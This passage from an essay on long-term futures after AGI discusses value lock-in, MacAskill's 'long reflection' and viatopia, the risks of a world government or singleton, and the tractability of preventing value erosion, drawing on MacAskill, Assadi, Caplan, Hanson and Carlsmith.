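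A reader of MacAskill's summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asks what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values kept fighting. Natural selection would continue among them, and the future would be no more settled than the course of life on Earth. MacAskill's longer paper partly answers this by suggesting that rivals might be unable to conquer one another or might sign treaties that AGIs enforced. If neither happened, the objection would succeed. Permanent values therefore depend on an end to dangerous outside competition, as does Bostrom's control of evolution.

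### Fixing a process instead of a result

People who distrust their own moral opinions might want to lock in a way of improving them. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes MacAskill and Toby Ord's proposal for a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats this as one version of "viatopia", his name for a society that is well placed to reach an excellent future without yet knowing what that future would be like.

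The choice of process matters less if careful people tend to reach the same conclusions. Assadi gives three reasons why they might. Many political disagreements may really be about facts, such as whether a policy reduces poverty, and better social science could resolve them. There may be moral facts to discover, as there are facts of physics. Even if there are no moral facts, human values may converge when people think them through. If none of this is true, anyone who designs the process partly chooses the result.

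A process can also remain formally open after it has closed in practice. A government that designed citizens to be content with its laws could hold free elections indefinitely without losing one. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may need new minds whose makers haven't fixed their opinions in advance, since older generations seldom change their views. This means deliberately accepting some value drift, because a society that prevented all drift would have nobody left to notice its mistakes.

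The debate would also need protection from competition while it lasted. Forethought's *better futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open, along with preventing autocracy and slowing an intelligence explosion. Expiry dates are a sensible precaution because they force people to decide again, but they don't work against a government that has reached lock-in escape velocity. Such a government could use a ten-year emergency to make sure it stayed in power afterwards.

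### The price of control

A world government could become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable because its rulers would have no outside world to compare themselves with. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, since it is easier to avoid all change than to avoid only the changes that threaten the regime. MacAskill adds that people who seize total power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

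A narrow purpose would not necessarily make the government less dangerous. Even if its only law were a ban on creating locusts, it might have to inspect every laboratory and computer that could be used to make one, and a later ruler could use the same inspectors against political opponents.

Hanson raises a different concern, which Assadi mentions in a footnote. Bodies, software, firms and legal systems all tend to decay with age, and a world government might too, because it would have no competitors to force it to perform well. Decay would make permanent tyranny less likely, since a government that could no longer run its police would eventually fall. The worst case, which combines Caplan's concern with Hanson's, is a regime that keeps its police efficient and lets everything else decay.

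Even a well-run government could preserve moral mistakes. Suppose a society has ten important moral beliefs, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is only 35 per cent, so making the whole set permanent would probably preserve at least one serious error. MacAskill mentions the American founders as people whose liberal values may last for a very long time, but their constitution required free states to return escaped slaves. Making only the amendment procedure permanent would not have solved this. Three quarters of the states must approve an amendment, and in 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of the 33, more than enough to block one. The amendment that abolished slavery came only after a civil war, which an AI built to enforce the constitution would have tried to prevent.

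Whether these risks are worth taking depends on the alternative. Suppose a well-run singleton would produce a future worth 100, a tyrannical one a future worth −50, and unrestrained competition a future worth 10. Trying to create a singleton is then the better choice only if the chance of it turning out well exceeds 40 per cent. If competition would produce a future worth 50, that chance must exceed two-thirds.

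This is why Carlsmith wants people to examine what a world of locusts would be like before they give anyone the power to prevent it. Locusts would have to build spaceships and keep learning, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He is less hopeful about beauty and kindness towards the weak, who have little to offer in return. He thinks such a world could well be very bad, and that this is likely enough to rule out simply letting competition run.

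The effort might also achieve nothing. Assadi measures how tractable value erosion is by how much the best realistic effort would reduce its probability:

tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given the effort)

If the effort lowers the probability from 21 per cent to 20.9, its tractability is 0.1 percentage points. Halving a separate 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would achieve a reduction five times as large. Assadi suspects that value erosion has low tractability, because the views that make it likely also imply that decision-makers have little influence over history. Someone who fears competition because nobody can control it therefore has reason to doubt that their own plan to control it would work.

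His objection is strongest against general attempts to change the course of history, and weaker against action at a moment when the means of control are new. Assadi himself thinks AGI could let humanity choose its future, and people may have much more influence while they are deciding how to build and govern it than before or afterwards. Even then, he suggests that promoting agreements between states may be more promising than promoting a world government. If an agreement fails, several independent powers can still try something else, whereas if a world government becomes a tyranny, nobody outside it is left to resist.
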